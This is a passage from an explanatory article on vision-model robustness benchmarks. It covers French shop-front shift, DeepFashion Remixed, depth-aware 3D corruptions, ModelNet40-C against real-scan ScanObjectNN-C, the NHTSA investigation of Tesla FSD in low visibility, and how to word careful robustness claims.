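| Style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 59.3% |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% |

Using images from an older camera or an earlier year barely changed the error, while using images of French shop fronts doubled it. The team points to differences in architecture and shop design, and found no comparable visible differences for the camera or the year. AugMix lowered the French error by 1.3 points. The other three methods raised it, including DeepAugment, which was very effective on renditions and simulated blur but added 2.4 points here. The team could keep each copy of the images for only 30 days, so it compared only augmentation methods. The effect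 of a larger network or more varied training data on this shift is unknown.

DeepFashion Remixed, a clothing test, varies how garments are photographed. The 48,000 training images show garments of medium size in the frame, partly hidden, from the side or back and without zoom. Eight test sets each change one of these properties. A picture can contain several garments, so the score is mean average precision, for which higher is better. ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on images like those in training and averaged 55.1 over the eight test sets. It scored lowest on small garments (39.4) and heavily hidden ones (41.2).

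No method changed this gap much. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K gave the best shifted average, 58.3, but it raised the ordinary and shifted scores by 3.2 points each, leaving the gap at 22.5. Random Erasure, an augmentation that deletes rectangles from training images to imitate hidden objects, raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which doesn't imitate hidden objects, raised it more, to 43.2. A developer therefore can't choose a method just because it imitates the expected problem. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend testing on several shifts, with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R as the minimum for ImageNet models.

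### Damage that follows the shape of the scene

Part of the gap between simulated and real damage arises because ImageNet-C's corruptions ignore depth, the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. They add fog without regard to distance and blur near and far objects alike. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) introduces 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth of the scene.

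Their fog follows the standard optical model. With *R*(*x*) for the clean colour of pixel *x*, *A* for the light that the fog scatters towards the camera, and *d*(*x*) for the depth,

$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big)\qquad\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here *t* is the share of the object's light that gets through, and β sets the thickness of the fog. With β at 0.05 per metre, a rock 10 metres away keeps 61% of its light and a lighthouse 50 metres away keeps 8%. The rock stays clear and the lighthouse nearly vanishes, as in real fog.

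To make a picture look out of focus, the program splits the scene into layers by depth, keeps one sharp, blurs each of the others according to its distance from that one, and recombines them. To add motion blur, it turns the photograph into a point cloud, moves a virtual camera through it, fills the gaps that open up behind objects, and combines the views, so near objects smear more than distant ones. It can also change the viewpoint so that one object hides another, but this needs a full 3D model of the scene.

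Ordinary photographs lack depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues used another network, MiDaS, to estimate depth. They tested this on scenes where the true depth was available. A model's errors on images made with estimated depth had a correlation of 0.79 with its errors on images made with true depth.

The evidence that these corruptions are realistic is indirect. The team rendered 200 out-of-focus images with both its own program and Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects package, and one model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. ImageNet-C's defocus blur matched the Adobe images much less closely. This shows that the team's program agrees with After Effects, but not how well either agrees with a camera.

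When the team applied its corruptions to ImageNet photographs, models ranked in broadly the same order as on ImageNet-C, but some leads shrank. ANT, a method that trains on noise chosen to be hard for the network, beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but only ties with it on the new images. Adding DeepAugment to AugMix also helped much less than on ImageNet-C. The pattern was the same on the real blurry photographs, which makes it more likely that part of the gain from augmentation on ImageNet-C is specific to flat, uniform damage.

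Corruptions that account for scene geometry also expose failures that 2D corruptions miss. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, object detectors handled most corruptions tolerably but failed almost completely on the 3D versions of motion blur and fog.

### Point clouds from real scans

ModelNet40-C has a similar weakness, because all its corruptions are applied to perfect CAD shapes, while real scans often have missing parts and bits of background even before corruption. Sun and colleagues chose CAD shapes knowing that earlier researchers had built ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned indoor objects, to expose the gap between models trained on synthetic shapes and models trained on real ones. *3D Test-time Adaptation via Graph Spectral Driven Point Shift* (2025) lists 2,309 training and 581 test objects in 15 categories for ScanObjectNN.

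*Sample-adaptive Augmentation for Point Cloud Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2023) introduced ScanObjectNN-C, which applies seven corruptions at five severities to the hardest version of these scans. ModelNet-C, the other CAD-based benchmark, uses the same seven corruptions, so the two sets can be used to compare CAD shapes with real scans. The scan results below come from *Target-Guided Adversarial Point Cloud Transformer Towards Recognition Against Real-world Corruptions* (2024). Both mCE columns use DGCNN as the reference, with its mCE set to 100.

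| Network | ModelNet40-C, average error | ModelNet-C, mCE | ScanObjectNN-C, mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 28.3% | 142.2 | 132.8 |
| DGCNN | 25.9% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PointNet++ | 23.6% | 107.2 | 96.9 |

PointNet comes last on ModelNet40-C, ModelNet-C and the real scans. PointNet++ beats DGCNN on ModelNet40-C and the real scans but trails it on ModelNet-C. Three networks are too few to show that ModelNet40-C's ranking holds in general, and PointNet++ leads by only 3% on the scans.

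The reasons for the ranking on ModelNet40-C don't seem to apply to the real scans. PointNet++ led on ModelNet40-C because it handled stray background points well, making about a third as many errors on them as DGCNN. On the scans, it made 95% as many errors as DGCNN when stray points were added throughout the space, and 55% as many when points were missing at random. Its advantage on stray points probably shrank because networks trained on real scans have already learned to handle clutter, so a design that ignores distant points helps less. However, the corruptions aren't identical, and no experiment here isolates the effect of the training data.

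The version of ScanObjectNN-C in the 2025 adaptation paper uses the same 15 corruptions as ModelNet40-C, so running the same networks on both sets would be a cleaner check. That check would still not show how the networks perform in vehicles, because neither set contains scans from the laser sensors on cars, which scan a whole street at once and may record a distant pedestrian with a handful of points.

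### When a system doesn't notice that it can't see

A US government investigation shows what a benchmark of this kind can leave out. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began investigating reports of crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and a driver's supervision. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), NHTSA estimated that 2.41 million vehicles had the system. It had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time it closed the preliminary stage of the investigation.

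NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, a deeper stage of investigation, on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The analysis concerns whether the system can detect that poor visibility has degraded its view and warn the driver in time. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system didn't detect the impaired visibility or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. According to the article, the conditions were sun glare, fog and dust, and a later Tesla update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

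The investigation behind these findings was still open on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). FSD is also a whole driving system, not a classifier, and nobody has linked the crashes to a score on ImageNet-C.

The ImageNet-C score doesn't measure what the investigators are asking about. It counts a wrong label as one error whether the classifier was certain or had almost no information, and a classifier gets no credit for reporting that an image is unusable. Of the three conditions, ImageNet-C includes only fog. Developers of a system that can hand over to a person should measure how often and how early it does so when it can't see.

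### How to word a claim

A careful claim includes the test, the score, the control and the training, and goes no further than the evidence supports. The examples below use benchmark results.

| Loose claim | Careful claim |
|---|---|
| "The model is robust to real-world corruption." | "On ImageNet-C, this ResNet-50 has an mCE of 53.6, against 76.7 for the same network with ordinary training. Its training included none of the test corruptions. On 1,000 naturally blurry photographs its error is 51.7%, against 58.7%." |
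| "The model generalises to art." | "The model labels 96.5% of ImageNet-R correctly without training on ImageNet's labels. Its training data probably included many renditions." |
| "The model is ready for 3D scanning." | "On ModelNet40-C, the model's error is 12.6% on average and 40.1% when one side of the object is hidden, against 7.0% on clean shapes. We have not tested it on scans from our own sensor." |

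The claim that one model ranks above another is safer than the claim that it is 20 points better, because the order of models has stayed the same on real images more often than the gaps between their scores.

Only images from the place of use support a claim about the error there. If the model gets a share *e* of *n* such images wrong, a rough 95% interval is

$$e\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

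A classifier that makes 50 mistakes in 500 pictures has an estimated error rate of 10%, plus or minus 2.6 percentage points. This margin assumes that the pictures are independent, and 500 frames from one foggy morning are equivalent to far fewer than 500 independent pictures. A claim for the headland camera could read: "On 500 photographs from this camera, taken on different days between March and August, the error rate was 10% (7.4% to 12.6%). Sixty of them showed fog, and the error rate on those was 40%. We have no photographs from winter."
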